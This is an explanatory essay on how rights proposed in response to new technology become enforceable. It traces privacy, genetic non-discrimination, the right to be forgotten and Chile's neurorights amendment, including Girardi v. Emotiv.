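# The track record of new rights proposed in response to emerging technology

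## What counts as a new right, and when is it enforceable?

A legal right is a claim that one person holds against another person, a company or a state. The best-known international list is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. In 1966 the Assembly adopted two treaties that put most of the Declaration into binding form, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. Scholars, campaigners and governments have since proposed additions. A new right is either one of these additions or a distinct application of an existing right.

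Five of the rights proposed in response to technology have drawn particular attention: neurorights, which would protect the brain and the data that devices record from it; cognitive liberty, a person's freedom to control their own mind; a right to have a human make certain decisions; a right to an explanation of an automated decision; and data portability, the right to move one's data from one service to another. All five are called rights, whatever their legal force.

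### The four parts of a working right

A right that works in practice has a holder, a duty-bearer, a definite duty and a remedy. The duty-bearer is the person, company or state that the right requires to act or refrain from acting. The remedy is what the holder can obtain if the duty-bearer fails in that duty.

If someone in England buys a kettle from a shop for use at home and it stops working after a week, they can return it for a refund under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which gives buyers 30 days to reject a faulty product. The buyer is the holder of this right, and the shop is the duty-bearer, which must refund the price. If the shop refuses, the buyer can bring a small claim in the county court.

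The buyer's claim depends on each of these parts. If the buyer gave the kettle to a friend, the friend would ordinarily have no claim, because the Act protects the consumer who made the contract. If the law gave everyone a right to a working kettle without putting the duty on the seller, the shop and the manufacturer could each send the buyer to the other. If the shop's only duty were to treat customers fairly, it could offer a voucher and do nothing more. If no court would hear the case, the buyer would have a valid claim but could not enforce it.

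Not all philosophers think a right must come with a corresponding duty and a legal remedy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Rights*, most human rights impose duties on someone, but some legal human rights do little more than declare high-priority goals. The entry treats these, which Joel Feinberg called "manifesto rights", as a weak but useful kind of right. Many people would also say that a prisoner tortured by the state has a right not to be tortured even if no judge will hear the case. The remedy matters for the narrower question of whether the law will help, and the entry says that legal enactment gives a right "a far more secure status for practical purposes".

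### Five stages

Rights also differ in how far they have got.

| Stage | What has happened | How a right can stall there |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | An official text contains the right, but no court or regulator can apply that text directly | States endorse the text and pass no law |
| Enacted | The right has passed into binding law, whether or not that law has taken effect | The government never brings the law into force, or gives no one the power to enforce it |
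| Enforceable | The law is in force, someone identifiable owes the duty, and a court or regulator can order compliance | Nobody complains, or a claim costs more than it could recover |
| Enforced | A court or regulator has applied the right and ordered a remedy or a penalty | One ruling binds one company and few people hear of it |
| Used | Ordinary people invoke the right in appreciable numbers, and not only campaigners in test cases | People invoke it and get an answer that does them little good |

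Stalling is common because different people control each step. Diplomats can declare a right in an afternoon and at little cost, since the text binds nobody. Enactment takes a parliamentary majority or a treaty that states ratify. After that a minister has to bring the law into force and find money for whoever will police it, and someone with a grievance has to know that the law exists. Success at one step gives the people at the next no particular reason to act. (The British Parliament passed an Act fixing the date of Easter in 1928, and no government has ever brought it into force.)

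Rights do not always go through these stages in order. A court can skip stages by interpreting an old law to include a new right, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2014 when it decided that people could have some search results about themselves removed. People can also use a right that no court has had to enforce, as when a shop gives a refund on request, which most do. Legal scholars tend to end their sequences earlier than this one. Kerstin von der Decken and Nikolaus Koch, whose scheme appears in Jimoh's *The Status of “New Rights” Before the African Human Rights Commission* (2024), trace a new human right from idea through emergence to full recognition. Their sequence ends once the right is legally binding, but much of what matters to the holder happens afterwards.

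### An enforceable right in practice: the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, contains all four parts. The holder is the person whose data an organisation handles. The duty-bearer, called the controller, is the organisation that decides why and how to handle the data. The duties are fairly specific. For example, a customer who asks a supermarket for a copy of their loyalty card data should normally receive it free within a month.

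If the supermarket ignores the request, the customer has two options. The first is to complain to a data protection authority, the independent regulator that every member state must have. The authority can investigate, order the company to comply, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case, so a complaint made in Vienna about a company based in Dublin depends heavily on the Irish regulator.

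The other route is for the affected person to sue the company directly, for compliance or compensation, without waiting for a regulator. Lawyers call the power to do this a private right of action. Virginia's consumer privacy law, for example, does not provide one. It leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so a resident whom a company ignores can complain but cannot sue. Even where people can sue, it may not be worthwhile, because the loss from one ignored request is usually small and lawyers are expensive.

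### Quality control at the United Nations

Complaints that new rights were appearing without such machinery behind them predate the GDPR by decades. In 1968 the American lawyer Richard Bilder concluded that, in practice, a claim was an international human right if the UN General Assembly "says it is". Philip Alston's *Conjuring Up New Human Rights: A Proposal for Quality Control* (1984) warned that the Assembly's authority was "in serious danger of being undermined".

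Alston, an international lawyer, had collected examples of rights then being proposed, including a right to sleep, a right not to be killed in a war, and a right to experiment with alternative ways of life. In 1982, six governments had put a draft declaration on youth to the Assembly that included a right to be associated with "the efficient management of a healthy educational climate". It is hard to say who would owe what to whom under such a right. Alston worried as much about the states voting on new rights as about the rights themselves. He thought that the more often states had to endorse new rights, the more blasé they would become, until they voted in favour as a gesture of goodwill to an ally.

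Alston did not want to settle the matter with a philosophical test because, according to Theilen (2021) in *The inflation of human rights*, he thought such tests imply more rationality than the UN has. He turned to procedure instead. His notes describe the slow routine of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law. A rapporteur studies the topic, governments comment on a provisional draft, and the commission revises it before a final report goes to the General Assembly.

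Two years later the Assembly adopted guidelines of its own. Resolution 41/120, the UN General Assembly's *Setting international standards in the field of human rights* (1986), covers new human rights instruments, which should:

1. be consistent with existing human rights law;
2. be fundamental in character and derive from the dignity and worth of the human person;
3. be precise enough to produce identifiable and practicable rights and obligations;
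4. provide, where appropriate, realistic and effective machinery for implementation, including reporting systems;
5. attract broad international support.

The third guideline covers the holder, the duty-bearer and the duty. The fourth comes closest to a remedy, but it applies only "where appropriate", and its one example is reporting, under which governments send periodic accounts of their own conduct to a UN committee. In its next resolution, adopted the same day, the UN General Assembly (1986) noted with concern how many of those reports were overdue. The Assembly only invited states and UN bodies to "bear in mind" the guidelines, though later writers sometimes suggest they are stronger. Jimoh, for example, presents them as criteria that new rights must fulfil.

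### How many got through

Jimoh counts more than fifty new rights awaiting recognition and only two that the Assembly recognised in twelve years: water and sanitation in 2010, and a clean, healthy and sustainable environment in 2022. He takes the low number as a sign that quality control works, which may be too generous, because a slow Assembly would produce the same number as a careful one. The number also depends on what one counts. OpenGlobalRights' *Human rights “inflation”*, an essay defending the growth of rights, mentions recent UN endorsements of a right to peace and of a declaration on the rights of peasants, neither of which is among Jimoh's two.

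The UN General Assembly declared a right to a healthy environment in 2022 but did not make it enforceable. The resolution passed on 28 July by 161 votes to none, with eight abstentions (UN General Assembly, *The human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment*, 2022). It called on states, international organisations and businesses to "scale up efforts" (UN News, *UN General Assembly declares access to clean and healthy environment a universal human right*, 2022). Everyone holds the right and nearly everyone has a duty under it, but nobody could say when a given company had scaled up enough, and the resolution created no body to decide. OpenGlobalRights' *The end of the beginning* recounts that, before the vote, Pakistan and Russia stressed that the text was a political declaration and not legal recognition of the right.

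In Verfassungsblog's *A Right Foundational to Humanity’s Existence* (2025), David Boyd, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and the environment and a leading advocate of the right to a healthy environment, counts 165 states that recognise it in law. Most did so before the UN General Assembly voted on its resolution, and he says at least ten have joined since. The 28 UN members he lists as not recognising it in law include Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, all of which voted for the resolution. The same right can therefore be enforceable in one country and only declared in another, so a claim that it "exists" means little unless it specifies the country.

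In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, found the right to be "inherent in the enjoyment of other human rights". Boyd reads this as unanimous endorsement of a binding norm and considers the debate over. There are two reasons to doubt so strong a reading. The opinion is not legally binding, as JusticeInfo's *Climate justice* (2025) points out. And by Boyd's own account, three of the judges wrote separately to call for recognition of the right as customary international law, the body of rules that bind states without a treaty. They would hardly have needed to if the court had already recognized it as such. Boyd also concedes that the opinion offers little guidance on what the right contains. Still, the court's reasoning gives lawyers in national cases an argument that the 2022 resolution did not, because it ties the right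 to treaty obligations that many states already have.

### Too many rights?

Alston's worry is one form of a wider complaint known as rights inflation, which the philosopher James Nickel summarises as the fear that "positing too many rights" will devalue them. Maurice Cranston made an early version of the argument in 1967 against welfare rights already in the Universal Declaration. He argued that overloading the list would push all talk of human rights into a "twilight world of utopian aspiration". Michael Ignatieff has since warned that treating everything desirable as a right erodes the legitimacy of a defensible core of rights.

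Theilen replies that the inflation objection contains no criterion for which rights are excessive, so anyone who raises it has to take one from elsewhere. Cranston used universality, practicability and paramount importance; Ignatieff kept only what is strictly necessary to any life at all; John Tasioulas looks for rights that come with obligations. These tests produce different lists of rights, and a person can accept any of them without caring about inflation. Procedural tests have the same problem, because letting the General Assembly decide requires a substantive reason for trusting it over a regional court or a treaty committee. Theilen also argues that the objection has political effects, because it casts activists' claims as a threat and leaves existing institutions as gatekeepers, which favours rights that leave markets alone.

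The reply works against using rights inflation to decide which proposed rights to accept. It is weaker against the underlying prediction that states and courts will take each right less seriously as the list grows. That is an empirical claim, and there is little evidence for it. Alston called his point about blasé voting "reasonable to assume", and the OpenGlobalRights essay calls the arguments against expansion serious but unproved. Theilen does not hold that more rights are always better, and agrees with many of the other objections to expansion.

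### Creating a right or reinterpreting an old one

People seeking protection against a new danger can propose a new right or argue that an existing one already covers it. Jimoh calls these the freestanding and derivative approaches. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which hears complaints under the African Charter, has taken the derivative approach. It found a right to water and sanitation, and later a right to food, in the Charter's articles, although the Charter mentions neither. According to Jimoh, neither the Commission nor the African Court has ever tried to recognise a freestanding right.

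The line between a new right and a new interpretation of an existing one is blurry. Residents who cannot sleep under a flight path can demand a right to sleep well or rely on the right to respect for private life, and Theilen uses this example to argue that the substance may be the same. Judges always make some choices when they interpret a right, and almost every new right borrows arguments from older ones. The OpenGlobalRights essay even says that truly new rights are rare.

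In practice, a derived right differs from a new one because it already has a court and a remedy, and its supporters don't need a new vote. It also has the same limits as the right it comes from, which is one reason cautious governments like the idea. The United Kingdom, for example, accepted the right to a healthy environment in 2022 as derived from existing rights to health and an adequate standard of living. For technology, the most important limit is often who bears the duty. Human rights treaties bind states, so a protection derived from a treaty right to privacy usually applies to a company only through the state's duty to regulate it. A legislature with enough votes can create a new right that binds companies directly, as the EU did in the GDPR.

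## What happened to new rights prompted by earlier technologies?

Photography, genetic testing and search engines each led people to propose a new right that became enforceable in at least one country. These cases give a fair idea of how long that takes, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. Failed proposals, such as the right to sleep, which appears in Alston's collection, leave no judgments or statistics to study.

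### Privacy and the camera

Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis's *The Right to Privacy* appeared in the *Harvard Law Review* in December 1890. The two Boston lawyers complained that "instantaneous photographs and newspaper enterprise" had invaded private life and that the law offered the victims almost nothing. Libel law covered damage to reputation, so it did not help someone whom a newspaper had embarrassed with the truth. Contract law had worked while cameras were slow, because anyone who wanted a portrait had to sit for it and so had an agreement with the photographer. In 1888 an English court relied on such an agreement to stop a photographer from selling copies of a customer's picture. When the judge asked during the hearing what would happen if someone took a picture "on the sly", the customer's lawyer replied that there would be no contract to rely on. By 1890 cameras were fast enough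 to photograph people without their knowledge.

Warren and Brandeis argued that judges already protected privacy under other names. Courts would stop a stranger from publishing someone's letters or diary, however worthless they were as literature. In 1849 an English court stopped a publisher from printing a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure. A description copies nothing, so copyright could not explain the result. Warren and Brandeis concluded that the courts were really protecting an "inviolate personality", and that judges needed no new principle to extend the same protection to a person's face, sayings and family life. Their argument was an early version of what Jimoh calls the derivative approach.

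Under the proposal, the victim could sue the publisher for damages, including for hurt feelings, and in a few cases get an injunction. Neither the truth of the story nor the publisher's good intentions would be a defence. The right would not cover matters of public interest, most gossip by word of mouth, or facts that people had published about themselves. Although the proposal identified a right-holder, a duty-bearer, a fairly definite duty and a remedy from the start, it took more than a decade to become law.

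New York's highest court rejected a right to privacy in 1902. The complaint in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902) alleged that a flour company and a box manufacturer had circulated about 25,000 prints of Abigail Roberson's portrait as advertising without asking her. She sued for $15,000 and an end to the advertisements. *Roberson v. The Rochester Folding Box Company* (2008), a law journal's retrospective, recounts that the lower courts accepted that she had a case, but the Court of Appeals reversed them by four votes to three. The majority could find no precedent and feared a flood of lawsuits, but added that the legislature was free to ban this use of people's pictures.

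After a public outcry, the New York legislature made it a crime in 1903 to use a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent, and let the person sue for damages and an injunction. The statute remains in force. It is much narrower than what Warren and Brandeis wanted, because it did not restrict gossip columns.

Two years later, the Supreme Court of Georgia went further in *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905). Paolo Pavesich, an Atlanta artist, had found his photograph in a newspaper advertisement for life insurance, above a testimonial he had never given. The judges unanimously allowed his claim, adopted the reasoning of the New York dissent and held that he did not have to prove a financial loss. According to *Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (Allen, 2012), the court was the first state high court to recognise a freestanding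 right to sue for invasion of privacy. The opinion drew on natural law and compared a man whose face is used to sell things to someone who is "in reality a slave".

Other states followed slowly. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser put the number of American privacy cases over the previous 70 years at a little over 300. Minnesota's highest court did not recognise the right until 1998, when it ruled for two women after a shop's photo laboratory had circulated a nude holiday picture of them. The North Carolina Press Association's *Media Law Handbook* notes that England, Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not recognise privacy as a common law right, but that this has changed quickly in recent years, partly because of the UK's Human Rights Act 1998. The handbook also calls the legal right to privacy a uniquely American invention, but Warren and Brandeis themselves pointed out that French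 law already had one.

The right also grew to cover government surveillance, which the 1890 article barely touched. Brandeis joined the Supreme Court in 1916, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *Louis Brandeis Co-Authors Pioneering Article* traces how his view of privacy had widened by 1928, when he dissented from a ruling that let federal agents tap telephones without a warrant. The Court came to agree with him on wiretapping in 1967. Since the 1970s it has also strongly protected the press, his original target, when it publishes true information it obtained lawfully. As a result, the right works better in the United States against an advertiser who uses someone's picture without permission than against a journalist who reveals details of their marriage.

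### Genetic discrimination

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) is unusual because Congress passed it before genetic discrimination was common. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill in 1995, and the final version became law in 2008 after votes of 95 to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. In the most notorious of the few known cases, the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway secretly tested blood from workers with carpal tunnel syndrome for a genetic trait. The railway settled for $2.2 million in 2002 under existing disability law. Supporters of the bill worried at least as much about fear of discrimination by insurers and employers as about actual discrimination, because that fear could keep people from taking genetic tests or joining medical research. The Act's findings list this as a reason for passing it.

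The Act has two main parts. One bars health insurers from using genetic information to refuse cover or set premiums. The other, according to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), bars employers from discriminating on the basis of genetic information, generally bars them from acquiring it, and requires them to keep any they hold confidential. "Genetic information" includes family medical history, so an employer can break the law by asking about relatives' illnesses on a questionnaire, even if no one takes a genetic test.

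The Act has large gaps. It does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. It protects people at risk of a disease but not those who already have it, who must rely on other laws. A health insurer therefore cannot charge a healthy woman more because she has a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer, but in most states a life insurer can turn her down.

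When the employment rules of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) took effect in November 2009, the regulator and the process for enforcing them already existed. A worker files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates and can sue the employer, and the worker can also go to court. EEOC (2025) lists GINA among the laws modeled on Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US ban on job discrimination.

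Few people have filed charges under GINA. The EEOC received 201 in fiscal year 2010, compared with 25,165 for disability. The EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) lists 238 for 2016, 206 for 2017, 220 for 2018, 209 for 2019 and 440 for 2020, when they made up 0.65% of all charges. The EEOC does not explain the 2020 increase, but the pandemic may have contributed, since an employer that asks whether a worker's relatives are ill is asking for family medical history.

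In each year from 2016 to 2020, the EEOC found no reasonable cause in more than half of the genetic discrimination charges it closed. Employers paid about $2.8 million over the five years to settle charges that included a genetic claim, or roughly $2,000 per closed charge, and some of that money was for other claims in the same charge. The agency also rarely sues. Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024* reports that GINA featured in 1.8% of the EEOC's 111 lawsuits that year, or two cases.

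The cases that did succeed were not much like the ones Congress had in mind. The EEOC's first GINA lawsuit, which the fabric distributor Fabricut settled for $50,000 in 2013, concerned a medical form that asked about family history. Its case against the retailer Dollar General, which paid $1 million in 2023 to settle genetic and disability claims together, also concerned questions about family history. The best-known jury verdict came in 2015, after someone repeatedly defecated on the floor of a grocery warehouse near Atlanta. The employer, Atlas Logistics, took cheek swabs from two workers it suspected and compared their DNA with DNA from the feces, but neither man matched. The judge held that the test was illegal even though it revealed nothing about the men's health. The jury awarded them $2.2 million, which a federal cap on damages reduced to $300,000 each.

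The low numbers have at least three possible explanations. The Act may have deterred employers, genetic discrimination at work may have been rare anyway, or workers may not find out when it happens. The charge figures can't distinguish between these explanations. They are evidence against the idea that the Act fixed a widespread problem, though its supporters mostly did not claim there was one. If the aim was to reassure people enough to take a genetic test, the number of charges doesn't measure whether the Act succeeded.

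### The right to be forgotten

In 2009, a Google search for Mario Costeja González turned up an old notice in the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* announcing the auction of his property to pay social security debts. The newspaper refused his request to take it down, according to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*. In 2010 he complained to Spain's data protection authority. It rejected the complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notice lawfully on a ministry's orders, but told Google to remove the links. Google challenged this, and a Spanish court referred the case to the EU's highest court in February 2012.

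In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos*, decided on 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Google. The court was interpreting a 1995 data protection directive, which predated Google. It held that a search engine is responsible for its own handling of personal data, even when the data is on someone else's page. People could therefore ask a search engine to remove results that appear under their name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant, out of date or excessive. The person's rights normally outweigh the company's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the page. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, there is an exception where the public has a strong reason to know, for example because of the person's role in public life.

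The European Commission had already raised a "right to be forgotten" in 2010 and put it into its draft of the GDPR in 2012. Article 17 of the final version lets people have their data erased on several grounds, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. There are exceptions for freedom of expression, legal obligations and some archives and research. When the GDPR began to apply, Google had been handling requests for four years.

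A search engine was an easy duty-bearer. Google handles around nine in ten searches in Europe, so one request to one company hides a page from most people who would look for it. Otherwise, a person has to write to every site that carries the information, and some of those sites have a good legal defence, as *La Vanguardia* did. Four of the ten sites from which Google has removed the most links are Swedish, and several of these publish people's addresses, birthdays or court records. Such sites have long been able to claim constitutional protection as publishers, so a request to the search engine is more likely to succeed.

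Delisting is also easy to carry out and limited in effect. Google removes the link only from searches for the person's name, and the page stays online, so a court can order it without censoring the article outright. EU law applied to Google because it had a Spanish subsidiary selling advertising. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *An internet search engine operator is responsible for the processing* (2014), the press release on the ruling, describes a simple procedure in which a person asks the search engine to remove the link and can go to the authorities if it refuses.

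Google opened an online form on 29 May 2014, 16 days after the ruling, and received more than 27,000 requests within days. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* counts 1,728,375 requests by mid-February 2025, covering 6.8 million web addresses. Google removed 51.3% of the addresses on which it had reached a decision. Annual requests grew from about 124,000 in 2018 to 177,000 in 2024. In Poland, they rose from roughly 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025, according to Polskie Radio.

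Most people who use the right to be forgotten seem to be ordinary people. Google classes 90.7% of requesters since 2016 as private individuals and under 2% as politicians or officials. Among the examples it publishes, it removed a 2003 news article about a Croatian family's living conditions and refused a Bulgarian politician who wanted 11 articles and blog posts hidden. But Search Engine Land reported in 2018 that the 1,000 most frequent requesters, mostly law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 14.6% of requests and 20.8% of delistings. *Insights about the first three years of the right to be forgotten* reports about 502,000 separate requesters in the first five years, by which time Google had received around 800,000 requests.

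The weak point is that Google judges the requests itself. It must weigh a stranger's privacy against the public interest, often from a short form, and its record is mixed. In 2022 Spain's regulator fined it €10 million, partly for making it hard for people to exercise the right to erasure. In October 2026 a Milan court ruled against it in a collective action by members of the association Algopolio. The court found its replies too standardised and automated to satisfy the GDPR, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026) reports that the court gave Google until 15 November to change its procedure and explain its refusals. Google said that dedicated staff examine each case carefully and that it would appeal.

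Google can refuse requests to remove search results more easily outside Europe. In August 2025, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Google had broken federal privacy law by continuing to show certain articles in searches for a person's name. The commissioner cannot issue binding orders, so a year later, with the links still appearing, the office had to ask a court for one, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026).

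### Speed and use compared

| Right | Early proposal | First legal remedy | Years | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (US) | 1890, Warren and Brandeis | 1903, New York statute | 13 | A little over 300 cases by 1960 |
| Protection from genetic discrimination (US) | 1995, Slaughter's bill | 2009, GINA in force | 14 | 201 charges in 2010, 440 in 2020 |
| Right to be forgotten (EU) | 2010, European Commission | 2014, Google Spain | 4 | About 177,000 requests to Google in 2024 |

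The starting dates are debatable. French lawyers discussed a right to be forgotten for people with old convictions long before 2010, and Wisconsin banned genetic discrimination in 1991. Different dates would change the gaps, but the right to be forgotten would still be the only one of the three to go from a court ruling to mass use within weeks.

The right to be forgotten was established quickly, partly because the EU's Court of Justice could apply a law that regulators already enforced. Warren and Brandeis also asked judges to build on existing law, but New York's judges declined to do so in Roberson's case, so the state needed a new statute. It passed one within a year because the decision had made people angry. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act had broad support but no comparable scandal, and it spent 13 years in Congress.

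The figures for use are less comparable than they look, since a lawsuit, a complaint to an agency and an online form take very different amounts of effort. A privacy claim in 1910 meant hiring a lawyer, while a delisting request takes a few minutes. Cost does not fully explain the differences in use, however, because filing a charge with the EEOC is free. People also have to know that something has happened to them before they can use a right. Anyone can search for their own name and see the result, but a job applicant rejected over a family history of Huntington's disease will probably not be told the reason.

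## Have neurorights protected anyone's brain data?

The best-known neurorights case ended in 2023, when Chile's Supreme Court ordered a company to delete the brain data of a former senator who had sponsored the constitutional amendment the court cited. Since 2024, four US states have added neural data to their privacy laws, which could protect far more people, but there is little sign so far that anyone has enforced those provisions.

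### What brain devices record

Most consumer brain-sensing devices are headbands, headsets or headphones that use electroencephalography (EEG). Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined electrical activity of very large numbers of neurons, blurred by the skull, and software looks for patterns in the signal. For example, some rhythms get stronger when people relax with their eyes closed, so a meditation app can turn a recording into a calmness score. Muse, Emotiv and Neurable all sell EEG devices to the public. Buyers use them for meditation, gaming and even monitoring productivity at work (Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin, *State of Mind*, 2026).

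The Emotiv Insight, the headset in the Chilean case, estimates how excited, relaxed or stressed the wearer is. It also recognises a few "mental commands", such as push, pull and rotate. Wearers have to train each command by repeatedly imagining the movement while the software records the pattern of brain activity. The headset can then detect that pattern, but it can't identify arbitrary thoughts.

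Implants get a much more detailed signal because their electrodes sit in or on the brain. Paralysed people use implants to control computers in clinical trials, including those run by Elon Musk's company Neuralink. Other devices send current into the brain. Surgeons implant deep brain stimulators to treat Parkinson's disease. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a headset from Flow Neuroscience that people with depression can use at home.

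Experts disagree about whether brain recordings can identify the person they come from. *Privacy and the Rise of “Neurorights” in Latin America* (Do, Badillo and colleagues) suggests that, with enough data, brainwave patterns may identify people better than fingerprints do. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino) says that in most cases the data cannot identify anyone outside highly controlled experiments. This matters because data protection laws generally cover only information that someone can link to a particular person.

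### The proposals

Two groups of academics published influential proposals in 2017. Marcello Ienca, an ethicist, and Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar, proposed four rights:

- cognitive liberty, the freedom to use neurotechnology or refuse it;
- mental privacy, which would stop others from collecting or using a person's brain data without consent;
- mental integrity, which would protect people from harmful interference with their brain activity;
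- psychological continuity, which would stop others from altering someone's personality or sense of identity without consent.

The other group, led by the Columbia University neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering, identified four areas of concern: privacy, identity and free will, the enhancement of mental abilities, and bias. Yuste had become worried about a decade ago, when his laboratory learned to decode activity in the visual cortex of mice and manipulate it with lasers. The Neurorights Foundation, which he co-founded, campaigns for five rights, listed by Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*:

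1. mental privacy;
2. mental identity, so that technology does not alter a person's sense of self;
3. free will, so that technology does not interfere with decisions;
4. fair access to mental augmentation;
5. protection from bias in the algorithms that neurotechnology uses.

Mental privacy is the easiest of these rights to turn into law, because a law can restrict what companies do with brain recordings. A judge enforcing a right to free will would need a way to tell a manipulated decision from an ordinary one. Fair access to augmentation would require someone to supply or pay for the technology, and the proposal doesn't specify who.

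### Chile's constitutional amendment

Guido Girardi, a doctor who was then a Chilean senator, began working with Yuste in 2019. On 7 October 2020 he and four other senators introduced a constitutional amendment and a separate bill with detailed rules. They wanted to add all five of the foundation's rights to the constitution. Legislators struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thoughts" and settled on a much shorter text that does not mention neurorights, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026).

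The Senate passed the amendment 39 to none in its final vote. The Chamber of Deputies approved it in principle by 143 to none, with one abstention. It became law on 25 October 2021. Its first sentence requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their lives and their physical and mental integrity. The second leaves regulation of the use of such technology on people to legislation, with special protection for brain activity and the information derived from it.

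The second sentence therefore puts its duty on Congress. It does not specify what a headset company must do, who should supervise the company or what a customer can claim. Belisario and colleagues, critics of neurorights, see the near-unanimous votes as a sign that nobody had debated the idea properly. They also consider the amendment redundant because Chile's constitution already protected mental integrity and privacy. It had explicitly covered personal data since 2018.

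### Girardi v. Emotiv

Girardi bought an Insight headset online from Emotiv, a San Francisco company. He created an account, accepted the terms and chose the free version of the software, which stored his recordings in Emotiv's cloud but did not let him export them. He then filed a *recurso de protección*, a court action for people whose constitutional rights are under threat. He argued that hackers could steal his brain data, and that others could sell it, identify him from it or use it in ways he had not agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept data for scientific and historical research after customers closed their accounts. He asked the court to order the company to delete his data and stop sales in Chile until it changed its privacy policy.

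Emotiv replied that he had consented at every step and could withdraw his consent at any time. It said its research data was anonymous and therefore outside Chilean data protection law, and that he had not shown any actual harm.

The Santiago Court of Appeals rejected his claim on 24 May 2023 because the dangers he described were hypothetical. It still ordered Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, since the company had said it was willing to.

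The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that judgment on 9 August 2023, holding that Emotiv had violated Girardi's rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. The judges relied partly on a 2006 Chilean law on research with human subjects, which requires people's specific consent to the scientific use of their data, even if it is anonymous. They held that agreeing to a product's terms was not enough. They also thought the authorities should examine technology of this kind before anyone sold it, and noted that the headset lacked a required customs certificate. The court ordered Emotiv to delete everything it had stored from Girardi's use of the device. It also told the customs service and the Institute of Public Health to review the headset and ensure that its sale and data handling complied with the law.

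Belisario and colleagues call the lawsuit a *mise en scène* designed to lend legitimacy to the bill still before Congress. Campaigners often bring test cases, and Emotiv had to obey the order whatever Girardi's motives were. But his case does not show how an ordinary customer would fare, because Girardi is a doctor who has presided over the Senate and helped to amend the constitution.

### The health agency and the missing law

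The Institute of Public Health finished its review in 2024 and concluded that Emotiv's Insight headset was not a medical device and fell outside its ordinary jurisdiction. Under Chilean rules, the institute's powers depend on a product's intended use, and the ability to measure brain activity does not make a product a medical device. Emotiv marketed the Insight for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that, as a result, no regulator clearly supervises the scores and profiles that consumer software produces from brain signals. Courts can still intervene, but only after someone sues.

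The bill that accompanied the amendment was supposed to supply the detailed rules, requiring consent for the use of neurotechnology and penalising companies and others who break them. The Senate has passed it, but the Chamber of Deputies has not. A committee of the Chamber took up the bill again in April 2026, five and a half years after it was proposed, and scheduled a session with experts including Yuste. In an article accepted for publication in July 2025, Belisario and colleagues had thought the bill unlikely to be revived.

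Other Latin American legislators have followed Chile's example, but most have not completed their reforms either. When Do and colleagues surveyed the region in March 2024, two proposals to amend the constitution were pending in Mexico and one in Brazil, while Colombia and Costa Rica were considering changes to their data protection laws. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul had already added mental integrity to its constitution in December 2023.

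### Would ordinary privacy law have produced the same result?

Deletion was the only part of the ruling that directly protected anyone's data, and the Court of Appeals had already ordered it while deciding against Girardi. Chile's 1999 data protection law gave people the right to have their data deleted, and Emotiv claimed to honour such requests. Pino Pino (2025), in *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”*, argues that a customer could have solved the problem by writing to the company. In his reading, the Supreme Court mentioned neurorights and the 2021 amendment but never interpreted either, so the case was really about data protection.

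Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues think ordinary data law is too weak for brain data. Chile's 1999 law did not list neural data as sensitive, and it exempted statistical data that could not be linked to a person, which was how Emotiv described its research archive. The researchers doubt that the archive was anonymous, and they point out that data can become identifiable later, as happened with tissue samples that hospitals collected before genetic testing existed.

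This is a good argument for a better data protection law, but a weaker one for thinking that the amendment mattered in Girardi's case. If Emotiv could find his recordings in order to delete them, they were not anonymous, and the 1999 law applied. If some of them really were anonymous, the rule the judges relied on came from the 2006 research law. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues themselves accept that the court could have classified neural data as sensitive by interpreting existing legislation, as European experts did with genetic data.

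The amendment may have helped Girardi get his case heard. Chilean courts normally expect someone who brings a *recurso de protección* to show a concrete threat, and Pino Pino thinks Girardi did not. He suggests that the amendment may explain why the Supreme Court was lenient. If he is right, the amendment got Girardi a hearing on the merits and an official review of the headset, though in its part of that review the health agency concluded that the device was outside its remit.

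In 2024 the Chilean Congress passed a general overhaul of the 1999 law. The overhaul takes effect on 1 December 2026 and creates a data protection agency that can fine companies. This could matter more to the next Emotiv customer than the constitutional amendment, because they could complain to a regulator instead of going to court.

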